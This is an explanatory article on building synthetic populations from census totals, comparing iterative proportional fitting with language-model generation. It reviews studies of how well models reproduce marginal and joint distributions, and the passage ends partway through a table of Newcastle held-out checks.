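# Synthetic populations built with large language models: matching population totals and inferring what the totals omit

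## What population totals determine and what they leave open

A synthetic population is a set of invented people or households whose combined characteristics match the published statistics of a real place. Each record resembles a census entry and might describe, for example, a 71-year-old woman who lives alone in a particular district and has no car. She need not correspond to a real person, but the whole set should contain the official number of women, people over 65 and adults without a car. These official figures are called the target statistics.

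Transport researchers have built synthetic populations with purely statistical methods since the 1990s. Researchers, companies and governments now also use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to write the records when they have little more than totals, and to add characteristics that the totals omit, such as income, health or opinions. How far anyone can trust the result depends on some old and fairly simple statistics, because totals determine much less about a population than they seem to.

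### Why simulations need invented people

Many policy models use microsimulation, in which a program takes a list of individuals, applies a rule or a model of behaviour to each of them, and adds up the results. Guo and Bhat, in *Population Synthesis for Microsimulating Travel Behavior*, mention economists who analyse tax policy this way, regional scientists who study changes in employment and welfare rules, and transport planners who compare ways of managing demand for travel. If a government cuts an allowance for high earners and raises one for parents, what a family gains or loses depends on both its income and its children, and separate tables of incomes and family sizes don't show which incomes go with which family sizes. Health models need even more detail about each person. Von Hoene, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Transferability of a Synthetic Population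 Generation Approach* that a simulation of heart disease has to record who smokes, who has diabetes and who takes medication.

Census offices keep their full records of people and households confidential. Ye, Konduri and colleagues (2009) write in *A Methodology to Match Distributions of Both Household and Person Attributes* that full household and personal information on a whole region is "virtually never available" to modellers. The offices publish totals for small areas, usually covering one or two characteristics at a time. Many also release microdata, a small anonymised sample of records of real individuals or households. These records give only broad locations. Guo and Bhat note that in the United States, the areas identified in the sample have at least 100,000 inhabitants.

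Elsewhere, less data is available. India does not publish its census microdata, so *Synthpop++* (2023), a method for building a synthetic population of the country, took its individual records from a separate survey of 42,152 households. *SPEW* (2017), a project to synthesise populations worldwide, reported that most countries had no totals for small areas either. In public health, census tables have fine geography but no health questions, while health surveys, as Von Hoene and colleagues explain, lack that spatial detail.

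### One thousand adults and two totals

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults. The census office publishes two totals: 300 are over 65, and 200 have no car. The council wants to run a minibus for older people without cars, so it needs to know how many adults are in both groups.

| | No car | Car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | ? | ? | 300 |
| 65 or under | ? | ? | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

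The figures along the edges are the marginal distributions, the shares for each characteristic taken alone: 30% and 70% for age, 20% and 80% for cars. The four empty cells would give the joint distribution, the share for each combination of the two. The council is asking about the top left cell, which the census office has not provided.

The totals limit how many older people can be without a car. The number cannot exceed 200, because only 200 people have no car, and it can be as low as zero, because the 800 car owners could include all 300 older people. Every whole number from 0 to 200 is possible, and each determines the other three cells of the table by subtraction, so 201 different tables match the published totals.

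Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. Dobra, Fienberg and colleagues state the rule for a table with two rows and two columns in *Confidentiality Protection and Utility for Contingency Table Data*. The count in a cell is at most the smaller of its row total and its column total. It is at least the sum of those totals minus the whole population, or zero if that is negative. In a retirement town where 800 of 1,000 adults were over 65 and 500 had no car, at least 300 would have to be both over 65 and without a car (800 + 500 − 1,000). Totals can sometimes narrow the possibilities a good deal, but for the original town they allow any number from 0 to 200, which is too wide a range to help in buying a minibus.

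One way to get a single figure is to assume independence, meaning that the share without a car is the same at every age. The overlap is then 300 × 200 ÷ 1,000, or 60 people. Independence is a substantive claim about the town, and it may be wrong. If people tend to give up driving as they age, 60 is probably too low.

More published tables narrow the range, but many possibilities can remain. Dobra and colleagues discuss a clinical trial of a painkiller with 193 patients, sorted by medical centre, patient status, treatment and response into 24 cells. Three of the four possible three-way tables determine four of those cells exactly, but are still consistent with 908 complete tables. Replacing one of the three with a simple table of treatment by response raises that number to 108,490. A published table that crosses the characteristics of interest is far more useful to a modeller than another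 total for a single characteristic, so it's worth looking for such a table before asking any model to fill the gap.

### Iterative proportional fitting

The standard way to fill in the cells is iterative proportional fitting (IPF), which W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan introduced in 1940. IPF starts with a table called the seed, which normally comes from microdata, and rescales its rows and columns in turn until their totals match the targets.

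Suppose the council finds an old regional survey of 100 adults. Of the 40 people over 65, 20 had no car and 20 had one. Of the 60 younger people, 12 had no car and 48 had one. The survey has too many older people and too many people without cars, but IPF will correct both.

The first step scales each row to add up to its target. The older row has 40 people and a target of 300, so both its cells are multiplied by 7.5, giving 150 and 150. The younger row has 60 people and a target of 700, so its cells become 140 and 560. The rows now match their targets, but 290 people have no car, where the census has 200. The next step therefore multiplies the "no car" column by 200/290 and the "car" column by 800/710. The columns then match, but the row totals are slightly off, so the rows are scaled again, and so on.

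| Step | Over 65, no car | Over 65, car | 65 or under, no car | 65 or under, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 20 | 20 | 12 | 48 |
| Rows scaled | 150 | 150 | 140 | 560 |
| Columns scaled | 103.4 | 169.0 | 96.6 | 631.0 |
| Rows again | 113.9 | 186.1 | 92.9 | 607.1 |
| Columns again | 110.2 | 187.7 | 89.8 | 612.3 |
| Final | 110.7 | 189.3 | 89.3 | 610.7 |

The answer settles at about 111 people, nearly twice the figure under independence.

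The extra 51 people come entirely from the seed. In the survey, the odds of having no car were 20 to 20 among older people and 12 to 48 among younger people, or 1 and ¼, so the odds ratio is 4. Statisticians use the odds ratio to measure association because it does not depend on how many older people or how many cars there are. IPF does not change it. The odds ratio is the product of the two cells on one diagonal divided by the product of the two on the other, so any factor applied to a whole row or column appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, and cancels. Every line of the table above has an odds ratio of 4, give or take rounding. Guo and Bhat give the general form of this result and add that, among all tables with the right totals, IPF finds the one with the smallest relative entropy with respect to the seed.

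A flat seed has the same number in every cell, so its odds ratio is 1. Scaling the rows gives 150, 150, 350 and 350. Scaling the columns then gives 60, 240, 140 and 560, which is the independence table again and matches both the row and column totals. *SPEW* makes the same point about places without microdata, where IPF amounts to assuming that the characteristics are independent.

IPF multiplies the seed's counts, so a combination absent from the seed stays at zero. If the regional survey had happened to include no older people without a car, IPF would have produced 0, 300, 200 and 500. Those figures match both census totals, and the council would conclude that nobody needs the minibus. Wider gaps can be detected, because a seed with no carless people of any age could not match the census total of 200.

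Guo and Bhat describe three usual fixes. A modeller can stop after a fixed number of rounds and accept a slight misfit. Another option is to merge categories until no cells are empty, though this makes the population less detailed. The third is to put a small number such as 0.01 in the empty cell, which lets the procedure converge but introduces an association that nobody observed. Beckman and colleagues, the transport modellers who first applied IPF to population synthesis in 1996, tried the third fix and did not recommend it.

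To turn the fitted table into people, the usual method draws records from the microdata until each cell has its quota, and copies each record whole, including the answers to every other survey question. If the woman of 71 reported an income of £14,000, her synthetic copy has the same income, although the targets included no income figure. Modellers filled in missing characteristics this way before language models, and the combinations they copied had at least occurred in a real person.

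### Fitting households and people together

Grouping people into households is difficult with plain IPF. The census counts households by size and people by gender. Guo and Bhat observe that no single table can cross the two, since its cells would have to count households and people at once. For years modellers fitted the household totals, included whoever lived in those households, and accepted that the mix of genders or ages was somewhat wrong.

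Ye and colleagues proposed iterative proportional updating, which gives each sampled household a weight and adjusts the weights to match each population total in turn. Their small example has eight households containing 23 people. Three households are of a type that should number 35 in the area, so each gets a weight of 35/3, about 11.7. The other five represent 65 households, so each gets a weight of 13. These weights produce 111.67 people of a certain kind, but the census total is 91, so the method multiplies the weight of every household with a member of that kind by 91/111.67 and leaves the other weights unchanged. One pass through all the totals reduces the average misfit from 91% to about 10%, and about 80 passes reduce it to 1%. The modeller then draws households at random in proportion to their weights. *Generating a synthetic population of individuals in households* (2012) describes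 repeating the draw several times and keeping the set that fits best.

Like IPF, the method can only reweight households that are already in the sample.

### What a language model supplies

A language model can stand in for the missing survey. Suppose it is asked to generate residents of a town where 30% of adults are over 65 and 20% have no car. It has to give each resident an age and specify whether they have a car, so its output will contain some association between the two. The totals do not determine this association, which comes from the text the model was trained on, some of it about ageing, driving and incomes. In the minibus example, the training supplies the odds ratio. It also supplies every inferred attribute, meaning a characteristic that does not appear in the target statistics.

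A flat seed has an odds ratio of 1 for every pair of characteristics, and a model trained on human writing should often be able to give a closer estimate. But suppose the true odds ratio between being over 65 and having no car is 4 in the town, and the model's records have an odds ratio of 10. Then about 142 of the 1,000 adults in the synthetic population are over 65 and have no car, when the true number is 111. Both populations contain exactly 300 people over 65 and exactly 200 without a car, so nobody can tell from the totals which one is right.

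Common-sense rules do not settle it either. *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling* (2025) describes a way to build populations from aggregate statistics, without microdata. It uses constraint programming, in which a solver searches for records that satisfy the totals and a set of logical rules. Such rules can exclude a married six-year-old, but they cannot determine how many 70-year-olds drive, since a 70-year-old with a car and one without are both possible. A population can therefore have any overlap from 0 to 200 and still score 100% on feasibility, the share of records that break no logical rule.

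Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, provides direct evidence that language models can get the strength of associations wrong. Robinson gave two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the profiles of 2,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey, 100 from each of 20 countries, and had the models answer as those people. Each request also included three other people's real answers as examples. Robinson compared 171 correlations between pairs of the models' answers with the same correlations among the real respondents. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship. Ignoring the sign, the correlations averaged 0.19 among the real respondents and 0.36 when the models answered for one person at a time. When the models answered for ten people in a single request, the average rose to 0.46 for Qwen and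 0.60 for Llama.

The ten-person requests also brought the individual distributions closer to the real ones, so a researcher who chose between the two procedures by marginal fit would have picked the one with the worse correlations. The models were still useful as a source of associations, because their correlations, though too strong, came in nearly the same order as the human ones from weakest to strongest. Robinson did not test larger commercial models, which may exaggerate correlations less or more. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026), an audit of a million synthetic Koreans, found the same general problem, with combinations of attributes that failed even where the totals matched.

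### Measuring the fit

Four measures of misfit recur in this literature. Suppose the target shares for three age groups, from youngest to oldest, are 30%, 50% and 20%, and a synthetic population has 34%, 46% and 20%.

Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is (4 + 4 + 0) ÷ 2, or 4 percentage points. Halving corrects for counting each misplaced person twice, once in the group with too many people and once in the group with too few. So 4% of the synthetic people would have to change age group to match the population's age shares, and no group's share can be off by more than 4 points.

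The standardised root mean square error (SRMSE) is, as *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (2025) defines it, the root mean square difference between the shares divided by the average share. For n groups whose shares add up to 1, this simplifies to the square root of n times the summed squared differences:

SRMSE = √(n × Σ(target share − synthetic share)²)

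Here the SRMSE is √(3 × (0.04² + 0.04² + 0²)), or about 0.098. A perfect match gives zero, and a bad one can exceed 1. Because n is in the formula, the same two four-point errors in a ten-group table would give 0.18. SRMSEs for gender and occupation are therefore not directly comparable, and papers do not always account for this.

To calculate Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, a measure from information theory, one averages the two distributions, measures how far each lies from that average using logarithms of the ratios between shares, and takes the mean of the two results. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no group in common. The age example comes to about 0.0015. Small errors produce very small values, so a JS divergence of 0.01 is less impressive than it looks. Some software returns the square root instead, which is 0.039 for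 the age example.

Unlike these three measures, Wasserstein distance takes the order of the groups into account. It measures how far values have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, 4% of people have to move by one age group, so the distance is 0.04 groups. If the surplus young people had come from the oldest group instead, giving 34%, 50% and 16%, TVD and SRMSE would be unchanged, but the Wasserstein distance would double to 0.08. To compare questions with different scales, Robinson divides the distance by the range of the variable. By this measure, Qwen's individual answers were off by an average of 12.7% of the scale when it answered for one person at a time, and 11.5% when it answered for ten at a time.

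All four measures can apply to single characteristics or to combinations, and that choice matters more than which measure one uses. Suppose the town's true overlap is 111 and a synthetic population has 60. Its SRMSE is zero for age alone and for cars alone, but about 0.20 for the four combinations of age and cars, with a TVD of about 10 points. *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time* (2026) computes SRMSE for single characteristics, pairs and triples.

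### Fitted figures and held-out figures

Any of these measures can be near zero simply because the population was fitted to the figures it is being compared with. If the builder used the age shares as a target, a good match on age shows only that the fitting worked. Evidence that the population resembles the real one has to come from a held-out check, a comparison with real figures that nobody used in building it. These figures might concern a characteristic that was not a target, or a combination of characteristics that were targeted only separately. *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time* used 90% of a whole real population as its test set, which is unusually thorough. Most researchers have only a survey or a few official tables to check against.

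Von Hoene and colleagues, who did not use a language model, show how wide the gap in accuracy can be between characteristics that are fitted to totals and those that are not. They used IPF to fit real answers from a national American survey to census totals for small neighbourhoods, producing synthetic adults with health characteristics, including 6.7 million for Virginia. The correlation between synthetic and real neighbourhood figures was close to 1 for the fitted characteristics (age, gender, race, education and income), though they did not tabulate it. For health, they compared the synthetic figures with outside data on vaccination, depression and smoking, and the correlations ranged from 0.53 for depression in New Jersey to 0.82 for smoking in Virginia in 2022.

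In a held-out check, the correlation shows whether the right neighbourhoods rank high, but not whether the synthetic rates are close to the actual ones. In Tennessee the correlation for depression was 0.74, yet the synthetic rates were wrong by 8.5 percentage points on average. In New Jersey, where the correlation was much weaker, they were wrong by 2.9 points. Health officials estimate the outside figures for depression and smoking with models that use another survey and census data, so some of the agreement may reflect shared assumptions about who smokes.

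Leaving a published figure out of the prompt does not necessarily keep it from a language model, because the training text may have included the census report or a newspaper article about it. The model may then reproduce the figure from memory, and that success would not carry over to a town or a question that nobody has written about. Unpublished figures and figures published after the model's training ended provide a stricter test.

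## Full Attribute Simulation: survey respondents generated from summary statistics

*Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task called Full Attribute Simulation (FAS) and illustrates it with a firm that has census summaries for a population but no individual records. A language model receives the summary figures, such as the share of people in each age group, and generates a whole set of respondents, including attributes that the figures don't cover. For example, the model might generate respondents' opinions on urban development for a city that knows only its residents' ages and genders.

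In the study's other task, Partial Attribute Simulation (PAS), the model receives part of a real respondent's survey record and predicts the rest. One prompt describes a respondent to the American National Election Studies who is 40, owns a home, earns between $5,000 and $9,999, takes no part in political activities and feels coldly towards both Mike Pence and Nancy Pelosi. The model must predict how this person would rate Clarence Thomas, the Supreme Court justice, from 0 to 100.

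FAS is much harder to check than PAS. In PAS, the supplied part of each record comes from a real person, so a researcher can compare the predicted part with that person's answers. A respondent generated in FAS has no real counterpart, so a researcher can only compare the whole generated set with a real one.

### The prompts and the surveys

Zhao and colleagues ran FAS on four public surveys with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and the 8-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 3.0 and LLaMA 3.1, all models from 2023 and 2024. They gave each model two kinds of prompt. The prompt for "zero-context" generation described the survey and gave instructions on format, but included no figures. The prompt for "context-enhanced" generation also included the shares of several attributes.

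For example, the longer prompt for the Residential Energy Consumption Survey (RECS), a 2020 survey of American households, specifies that 54.08% of householders are women, 20.87% are aged 61 to 70 and 32.61% are retired, and gives the share living in each state. The model must generate 2,000 households in 100 batches of 20 rows.

Each row contains only three numbers: the household's electricity use, its electricity cost and its total energy cost. There are no columns for age, gender, employment or state, so one can't look up how much electricity retired households use or check that 32.61% of the households are retired. This is odd, because the formal definition of FAS involves approximating the joint distribution of all the attributes. Zhao and colleagues give the relationship between income and electricity spending as an example of what the model would infer.

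They also liken context-enhanced generation to rejection sampling, which draws candidates and discards those that don't fit, but the printed prompt includes no such step. The model reads the shares once and generates rows, with no feedback between batches on how far the rows are from matching the shares. The builders of synthetic households for Newcastle and Dar es Salaam later used such feedback.

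The attributes in the two kinds of prompt varied considerably between surveys. The last two columns of the table give GPT-4 Turbo's average scores (higher is better).

| Survey | Shares supplied in the longer prompt | Inferred attributes scored | Without shares | With shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (GSS), US, 2022 | Opinions on military, crime and education spending | Opinions on environment, health and city spending | 0.649 | 0.686 |
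| Trell, users of a video site, 2020 | Age group, city tier, viewing and posting habits | Total views, videos watched per day on weekdays and weekends | 0.332 | 0.362 |
| Young People Survey, 2013 | Tastes in music and some kinds of film | Liking for action, documentary, thriller and comedy films | 0.701 | 0.721 |
| RECS, US, 2020 | Gender, age, employment, state | Electricity use, total energy cost | 0.638 | 0.640 |

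### What the scores mean

The score starts from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up, over all the possible answers, the synthetic share times the logarithm of the ratio between the synthetic and real shares. It is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. Zhao and colleagues convert a divergence D into a score between 0 and 1:

score = ln(1 + 1/D) ÷ (1 + ln(1 + 1/D))

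This formula gives fairly high scores to mediocre matches. Suppose real people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the synthetic people answer yes. The divergence is 0.193 and the score is 0.65, roughly what GPT-4 Turbo achieved on the GSS without any figures. If 75% answer yes, the score is about 0.68, close to GPT-4 Turbo's result with the figures. Even a population in which everyone answers yes gets 0.47, which is higher than the Trell scores.

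The direction of the divergence also matters. Each term is weighted by the synthetic share, so an answer that no synthetic person gives adds nothing to the sum. A population that left out a real minority of 10% and kept everyone else in proportion would score 0.70, which is better than any model's average on the GSS, but it would not help a council trying to find that minority.

Adding the summary figures raised the score in 13 of the 16 combinations of survey and model. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 Turbo on RECS and LLaMA 3.1 on Trell and the Young People Survey. LLaMA 3.1 had the largest gain, from 0.383 to 0.553 on RECS. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score on all four surveys with the figures, though without them it scored slightly below both LLaMA models on the GSS.

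Percentage changes in the score can understate an improvement. For opinions on environmental spending, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose by about 8%, from 0.650 to 0.701, but the divergence implied by the formula fell by over 40%, from 0.186 to 0.107. So the figures did help in places, most clearly in the GSS.

Many of the other changes are too small to interpret. Zhao and colleagues ran each FAS condition once, arguing that the many batches within a run provided enough variation. But batches from one prompt can all share the same error, and the results don't show how much the batches varied. The FAS gain on RECS, for example, was 0.002. In PAS, where they ran everything three times, GPT-4 Turbo's scores for household electricity use had a standard deviation of 0.057 when the prompt contained no example answers.

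The FAS results also lack a simple baseline, such as the score a researcher would get by spreading people evenly over the possible answers or by using last decade's survey. Without one, 0.65 shows how far the models were from the real distribution, but not whether they were more accurate than these simpler methods.

Some output was unusable because the models generated too few rows or wrote a description instead of a table. Between 15% and 58% of the LLaMA models' outputs failed in one of these ways. The GPT models almost never failed on the GSS and Trell, but failed moderately often on the more complex surveys. Newer models are much less likely to make formatting errors.

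### Supplied and inferred attributes

Zhao and colleagues scored only attributes whose shares they had not supplied, so the scores are not inflated by the model copying numbers from its prompt. The FAS test is therefore a held-out check, though only of one attribute at a time.

Most of the test, though, is not relevant to the firm with census summaries. In the GSS, the supplied figures were other opinions on public spending. People's views on education spending probably help predict their views on health spending, but a census doesn't collect either. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026), a review of the statistics behind such methods, notes that supplying prior attitudes changes the task if the intended application starts with only demographics. The Young People Survey has the same problem, and the Trell prompt mixed demographics with viewing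 habits. RECS is the only one of the four in which the model received purely demographic shares and had to infer something else, and there the best model barely improved.

The RECS shares don't describe American households very well either. The prompt gives California 6.23% of households and Alaska 1.68%, but about 12% of Americans live in California and 0.2% in Alaska. The figures look like raw counts from a survey that deliberately over-represents small states, without the weights that would correct for this. Hou and Wang note that a comparison with unweighted records measures how closely data match those records, not the population they were drawn from. If Zhao and colleagues left the energy figures unweighted too, a perfect score would have meant reproducing the survey's sample.

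Even if a model reproduced the supplied shares exactly, with 32.61% of its households retired, that would be no evidence about their electricity use. Replacing every electricity figure in the dataset with a random number would leave the share of retired households unchanged.

Even if both distributions are right, the overlap between them could be wrong, as in the minibus example. The simulated cost of a rebate for retired households that use a lot of electricity could then be wrong too. Hou and Wang add that errors can cancel in an average, so a population with the wrong mix of people and the wrong behaviour for each group may still have the right mean.

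The study's electricity results incidentally illustrate how little a single distribution reveals about individual households. Electricity use was also a target in PAS, where the models received the profiles of real households and predicted each one's consumption. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.565 on that task without examples, lower than the 0.627 it scored in FAS with no figures. Both LLaMA models also did better when inventing households than when predicting for real ones. A likely reason is that separate predictions cluster around typical values, while a model generating a list of 20 households tends to vary them. The list may then have a more realistic spread even if the model is no better at identifying which households use the most.

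How well the models linked attributes in PAS depended heavily on the information in the profile. GPT-4 Turbo, again without examples, correctly predicted whether respondents had attended a political meeting 84% of the time, but the profiles included their other political activities. It was right 20% of the time on a five-option question about work-life balance and 34% of the time on three-option questions about stress, mood and social difficulties, which is about what random guessing would achieve. The profiles may have contained little information relevant to these questions, in which case no method would have done well. But a firm that used a model to fill in such attributes from a census would still get plausible-looking answers.

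### The same task with newer models

Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, ran the separate checks that FAS lacks, on much newer models. They took 1,000 records of Japanese patients with hip fractures and calculated the average, standard deviation and range of nine numerical variables, such as age and length of stay, plus the shares of patients by fracture type, operation and sex. In September 2026 they gave these figures, but no correlations, to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash and asked each to generate 1,000 complete patient records with clinically plausible relationships between the variables.

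| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the supplied means, in standard deviations | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Average error in 36 correlations that were not supplied | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.105 |
| Largest error in any of these correlations | 0.411 | 0.713 | 0.262 |

Gemini matched the supplied means almost perfectly, and GPT matched them worst of the three models. But GPT had the smallest average error on the correlations, so a model's fit to the supplied figures was as poor a guide to its accuracy on other figures here as in Robinson's test.

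Some of the individual errors are large. Among the real patients, the amount of rehabilitation had a correlation of 0.73 with length of stay, as expected, since people who stay longer have more sessions. In Claude's data the correlation was 0.02. Momosaki and colleagues also fitted a formula to each synthetic dataset to predict how independent patients would be at discharge, then tested it on the real patients. The formula fitted to GPT's data explained 17% of the variation and the one fitted to Gemini's explained 15%, compared with 26% for a formula fitted to real data. The one fitted to Claude's data did worse than predicting the average for everyone.

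Each model generated only one dataset, so the results are weak evidence about which model is best. Momosaki and colleagues also didn't compare the datasets with a population in which the variables were independent, so they can't say how much the models' medical knowledge added. Still, the models are at least two years newer than those in the FAS study, and they still reproduce the structure they were given better than the structure they had to infer.

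*Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026) tested 15 models on five kinds of statistical pattern from seven real social surveys, including the GSS. It found that models with little information about each person also tend to reduce the variety of real people to a few simplified types. Training on data from the field improved results in preliminary tests.

Huang (2026) observes in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* that methods which match the answers to each question can fail to reproduce how one person answers a whole survey. In Huang's method, one model generates the answers in sequence, so that later answers can depend on earlier ones. Huang then adjusts the joint distribution to fit the shares that a second model predicts for each question. This resembles IPF with a language model's output as the seed. On two social surveys, the method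 reproduced patterns across questions more accurately than the alternatives.

### Whether the models had seen the surveys

All the surveys in the FAS test were public, and their data collection had ended before any of the four models came out. Zhao and colleagues named the survey in the RECS prompt and told the model that its records "should closely reflect the RECS dataset". They do not list possible exposure to the surveys in training as a limitation.

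This omission is common. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers on language models and tables and found that none had tested for this, though all used public datasets that were almost certainly in the training text. In *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025), every model tested could name the American Community Survey from its column headings and first few rows. That survey is one of the eleven that Zhao and colleagues used for PAS.

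However, a model that recognises a dataset cannot necessarily reproduce its contents. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark that tests how accurately models answer questions about real population distributions, looked for signs that LLaMA 3 8B and Phi-4 had memorised its questions and answers. A model should be both unusually certain and unusually accurate on answers it has memorised, but certainty and accuracy did not go together. This test could detect memorised questions, but the models might still have been trained on a report containing the underlying percentages.

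The FAS scores are the best evidence against simple recall. When given no figures, all four models scored between 0.649 and 0.652 on the GSS. A model that reproduced the published percentages from its training data would have scored close to 1. Vaguer knowledge of American opinion from training could still have contributed. The hip fracture data are a cleaner test because they came from a restricted hospital database and covered patients admitted in 2025.

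### The claims for policy work

Zhao and colleagues present their methods as "scalable and cost-effective tools" for social research and policy evaluation, and FAS in particular as a foundation for evidence-based policy design. Their conclusion in a revised version of the paper is more cautious. There they describe the benchmark as a diagnostic tool for choosing models and calibrating expectations. They recommend using synthetic data to complement surveys, and say they evaluated statistical similarity but not whether the simulated people behave like real ones. Most of their datasets come from North America and Europe.

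They also warn that models can amplify biases, so that predictions of income from education, for example, might show larger gaps between genders or races than the real data do. The FAS scores can't detect this because they don't compare groups, which a policy analyst would usually want to do.

The evidence supports using a model such as GPT-4 Turbo only for a rough guess at the distribution of one unknown attribute, and related survey totals may improve the guess. An analyst with no other estimate might start with that guess. The FAS test does not support using the model to estimate how many retired people have high energy bills, or what they would do if the price rose.

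Realistic answers may not be a useful guide to whether a simulation can estimate treatment effects. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three language models to simulate an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The similarity between simulated and human answers was only weakly correlated with the accuracy of the estimated treatment effects, and choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers sometimes made the estimated effects less accurate.

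## Newcastle and Dar es Salaam: households generated from census totals

The models in the FAS study had no feedback on how well their rows matched the target shares. *A large language model framework for sample-free population synthesis* (Jones, Dawson and Mills, 2026) describes a method that supplies this feedback throughout. The method is "sample-free" because it uses published totals and no microdata, and it produces whole households. Jones and colleagues intended it for agent-based models, simulations in which each invented person makes decisions and affects others, for example during an evacuation or an epidemic.

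### The feedback loop

The modeller supplies target shares for age, gender, household size and household composition. The modeller also sets a format for the records, which might require age to be a whole number from 0 to 120, and rules such as one head per household. The method then repeats four steps until the population is large enough.

1. A program writes a prompt containing the instructions, the format, the target shares and the shares in the population so far.
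2. The language model proposes one or more households, listing each member's age, gender and relationship to the head.
3. The program checks each household against the format and the rules. It returns an invalid household to the model with an error message, and gives up after three attempts.
4. The program adds the valid households to the population and recalculates the shares for the next prompt.

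Suppose 30% of households should contain one person, but only 24% of those generated so far do. The next prompt includes both figures, and the model can respond by writing a one-person household.

Jones and colleagues adopted this design after a preliminary experiment in which the prompt contained the targets but not the current shares. The fit was poor because the model did not choose characteristics in the specified proportions.

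Newer models have the same weakness. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, for 1,000 random draws from each of 15 distributions, with one draw per request. Ten failed the statistical test on every distribution. In a task closer to population synthesis, they gave six models census shares for gender and ethnicity and asked for descriptions of people wearing coats, one person at a time. GPT-4o described men 75% of the time, against a target of 49.5%, and described no Hispanic people, against a target of 20%.

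Giving a model the right proportion does not ensure that its output will match it. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat that figure correctly, but its simulated flips don't follow it.

A record of earlier draws does help. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1,024 separate requests to pick one of four servers with equal probability, and one server was picked only about 0.1% of the time. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro came reasonably close to drawing the digits 0 to 9 with equal probability when each request listed all the earlier draws, but not when it gave only the latest one. The current shares in Jones and colleagues' prompt probably work in a similar way. The model can compare two columns of percentages and write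 a household from an underrepresented group instead of drawing at random. But this corrects only the shares that appear in the prompt.

### Targets in 109 countries

Jones and colleagues used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o for all their main tests. In the broadest test, it generated 500 households for each of 109 countries from United Nations figures and, for the UK, the census. The table gives the SRMSE for each target.

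| | Median country | Mean | Worst country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.044 |
| Household size | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.173 |
| Household composition | 0.062 | 0.096 | 0.384 |
| Age | 0.128 | 0.157 | 0.491 |

Dividing an SRMSE by the number of groups gives the typical error per group. There were nine age groups, so the median country's age shares were typically off by about 1.4 percentage points, and the worst country's by about 5.5. The typical error for gender was 0.15 points. Age is harder to fit because adding one person of the right age usually means adding a partner, parents or children, and the ages within the household have to be plausible together.

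All four characteristics were targets, so the table shows only how well the loop steers the model. The fit was good in India and Indonesia and worst in Qatar, the Maldives and Jordan. Qatar and the Maldives have far more men than women because of migrant labour, and Jordan hosts many refugees. Qatar's synthetic population had too many people under 20, although every prompt contained the correct shares. Jones and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o gave families too many children, or that it failed to produce adult children living with their parents. Twenty repeat runs for Qatar all had a similar shape, so averaging several runs would not have helped much.

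African countries had the highest median SRMSE of any continent, but part of that gap comes from the choice of measure. In Nigeria, Madagascar and Sudan, GPT-4o generated too many people in their thirties and too few in their twenties. Wasserstein distance penalises errors between neighbouring groups less, and by that measure the results for African countries were considerably better.

Jones and colleagues tried to predict the misfit from four characteristics of each country and found no strong association. A modeller therefore can't easily tell in advance whether a country's synthetic population will fit well, but can easily check afterwards, at least for the targets, because their correct figures are known.

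### Newcastle: the fitted totals

Newcastle upon Tyne had the best data, with every target taken from the 2021 census. GPT-4o generated 42,500 households containing 97,238 people, about a third of the city's population. The SRMSE ranged from 0.001 for gender to 0.158 for household composition. GPT-4o generated too many couples and too few households in the "other" category, which includes housemates. The number of two-person households was correct, so it had apparently replaced unrelated people sharing a home with couples, which is a significant error for a university city.

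Generating more households did not fix the poor fit on composition. Most of the improvement in fit came within about the first 800 households, after which the age shares kept improving slowly but composition hardly changed. The vague label "other" may partly explain this. The 109-country test had separate categories for non-relatives and extended family, and its composition fit for the UK was better than the fit for Newcastle.

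Jones and colleagues also generated 20 independent populations of 800 households. The mean SRMSE was 0.003 for gender, 0.032 for household size, 0.110 for age and 0.231 for composition. Every run had too many couples, and the runs consistently had too many people in their thirties and too few over 80. The article's original chart of these runs mistakenly showed a preliminary experiment. Jones, Dawson and Mills's *Correction* (2026) replaces the chart but does not change the averages.

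### Newcastle: the held-out checks

The census also has cross-tabulations for Newcastle, such as age by household size, which GPT-4o never received. Jones and colleagues compared the frequency of each combination in the synthetic population with its real frequency. They summarised the agreement as R², which is 1 for a perfect match. These are the averages over the 20 runs:

| Cross-tabulation | Combinations | Mean R² |
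|---|---|---|
| Household size by gender | 16 | 0.948 |
| Age by gender | 18 | 0.891 |
| Household composition by gender | 14 | 0.778 |
| Household composition by size | 28 | 0.666 |
| Age by household size | 72 | 0.633 |
| All four characteristics | 256 | 0.576 |
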